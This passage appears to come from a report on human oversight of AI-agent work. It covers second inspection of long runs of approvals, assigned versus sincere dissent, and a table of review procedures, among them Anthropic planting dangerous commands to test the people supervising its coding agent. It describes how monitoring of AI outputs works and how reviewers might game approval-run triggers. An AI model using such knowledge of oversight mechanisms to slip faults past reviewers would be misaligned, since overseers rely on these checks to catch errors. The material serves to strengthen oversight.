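Yu and colleagues also suggest a second inspection when one reviewer has approved many of an agent's changes in a row. This check would target habituation or automation bias more than social trust. It is easy to implement because the review software already records approvals, but the number of consecutive approvals that triggers it matters a lot.

Suppose 5% of changes have a serious fault and a careful reviewer finds and blocks 70% of these. She blocks 3.5% of all changes, so she has a 49% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. A run of 20 approvals is therefore little evidence of whether she is reading the changes. Her chance of approving 100 in a row is under 3%, so a run that long would justify a closer look. But if the agent improves and only 1% of changes are seriously faulty, a careful reviewer has about a 50% chance of approving 100 in a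 row.

A reviewer who knows the limit on consecutive approvals can end a run by complaining about a variable name. The second inspector should therefore look for faults in the approved changes rather than treat the run itself as misconduct. Yu and colleagues propose dashboards that show reviewers their own approval rates beside data on later defects, which would help distinguish careless reviewing from better code.

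### Assigned and sincere dissent

Another way to lower the objection cost is to make objecting somebody's job. If the company appoints Jonas to argue against a release, nobody can accuse him of disloyalty for doing so, and his s falls close to zero. A company could appoint such a critic for a launch meeting right away.

A critic who doesn't believe their own objections may have less influence. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement led people to produce more and better solutions than playing devil's advocate did. The experiments don't show which arrangement catches more faults in code or in a risk report.

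A simple calculation suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty. Ruth objects only when she is worried, which happens with 70% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. When she objects, there is a 42% chance that something is wrong. Jonas, whose job is to object, objects to 90% of faulty changes and 60% of sound ones. His objection raises the chance from 5% to only about 7%. Colleagues would be right to give less weight to the mere fact that he objected.

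His reasons can still be valuable, because colleagues can check them. If he writes that the billing fix charges a customer twice when a payment times out, it doesn't matter whether he was worried before he started looking. Assigned critics should therefore have to give specific, testable objections and be free to report that they found none. Without that freedom, they will raise trivial objections. In this example, Jonas raises 57 mistaken objections per 100 changes, which take his colleagues more than 28 hours to answer at half an hour each.

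An assigned critic can also give a company an excuse to ignore people who really disagree. In the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked only the five employees who gave unwelcome answers to reconsider, and appointing another critic would not have corrected this selective follow-up. The company could have also contacted some of the other eleven respondents, or let the five write their own explanations for the decision-makers to read.

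Protecting sincere dissent takes more work than appointing a critic. Reviewers need a private way to record their opinions before a meeting, and someone has to include the minority's reasons in the report without softening them. Dissenters' objections also have to change the outcome sometimes, or dissenters will have little reason to raise them.

### Use on AI outputs so far

Some companies already use parts of these procedures on AI outputs, but they have rarely measured how many more faults people find as a result.

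| Procedure | Use with AI outputs | Evidence that people find more faults |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and repeated checks | Proposed here for outside evaluators | From Gujarat's pollution audits only |
| Independent double-checking | Companies require second approvals, but often show the first | Mixed, from simulations with nurses |
| Planted faults | Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a test of people supervising its coding agent | It measured detection but didn't test whether planting improves it |
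| Rotation | Yu and colleagues propose it for AI-written code | Untested on AI-written code |
| Inspection of long approval runs | Yu and colleagues propose it for AI-written code | Untested on AI-written code |
| Assigned criticism | Anthropic has had a team and a Claude model criticise risk reports | Published criticisms, but no comparison with reports that had no critic |

Anthropic's planted commands revealed a problem that approval records would not have shown. A company could use the same method to compare the other procedures. It could randomly choose which of an agent's changes go to a rotating reviewer, or which second reviewers can see the first approval, and plant the same faults in both groups. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would again take about 350 planted faults in each group. At the airport's planting rate, a team of thirty would need more than a year and a half to review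 that many.
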